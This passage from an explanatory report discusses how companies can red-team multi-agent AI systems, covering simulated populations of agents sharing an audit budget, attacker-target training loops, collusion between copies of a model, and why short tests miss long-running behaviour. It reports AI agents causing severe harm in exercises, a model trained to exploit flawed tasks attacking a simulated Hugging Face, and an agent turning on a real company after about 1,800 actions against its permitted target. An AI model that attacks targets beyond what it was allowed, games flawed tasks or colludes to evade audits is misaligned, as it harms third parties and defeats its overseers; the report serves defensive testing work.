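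Payoffs can also depend on what the other agents are doing, for example when they share an audit budget. With three moves and 1,000 agents, there are 501,501 possible mixes of moves, far too many to simulate. A company could simulate 10 agents in place of the 1,000, which leaves 66 mixes, and use a population model to estimate the rest. With five moves, even 10 agents have 1,001 mixes, so the company would have to drop moves that are never worth making.

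MaMa already repeats much of this cycle, with one model proposing a design and another attacking it. It then picks the design with the best score, but doesn't calculate what behavior a population of self-interested agents would settle into. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar loop in which a new attacker trains against each improved target.

The search ends when the attacker stops finding moves that benefit it, but a stronger attacker, or the same one with more time, might still find one. An attacker that controls only one agent will miss collusion, so the company should sometimes let it control two agents, or every copy of a model.

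### New models, new tools and learning after release

Test results for one model don't necessarily apply to another. In Anthropic's exercises, the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. Training can also make a large difference. In a simplified copy of the July incident, none of eight production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs.

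Attackers and defences only partly transfer to new models. The PROBE auditor broke 8 rules instead of 11 when it faced a target that it hadn't trained against, from another model family. MaMa's designs kept average safety scores of at least 3.7 with other models, but its attacker can't change the tools or the communication links. New tools also allow moves that no earlier simulation or red team could have tried.

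The tests also don't cover long tasks. The bargaining games lasted at most 10 turns, PROBE's evaluation conversations eight, and MaMa's runs 50 messages and tool calls. Anthropic's incidents came from runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the incident Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target before turning to a real company, so a test that stopped after 50 actions would have shown it following its instructions.

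Agents that learn after release are harder still to test, because the targets in all three red-teaming studies stayed fixed while the attackers practised. A company can repeat its tests whenever it changes a model or a tool, but an agent that keeps notes or reads what others have tried can change without any update from the company. To catch such changes, the company would have to test copies of its working agents, with their current notes and shared records, often enough that a new trick doesn't spread between tests.
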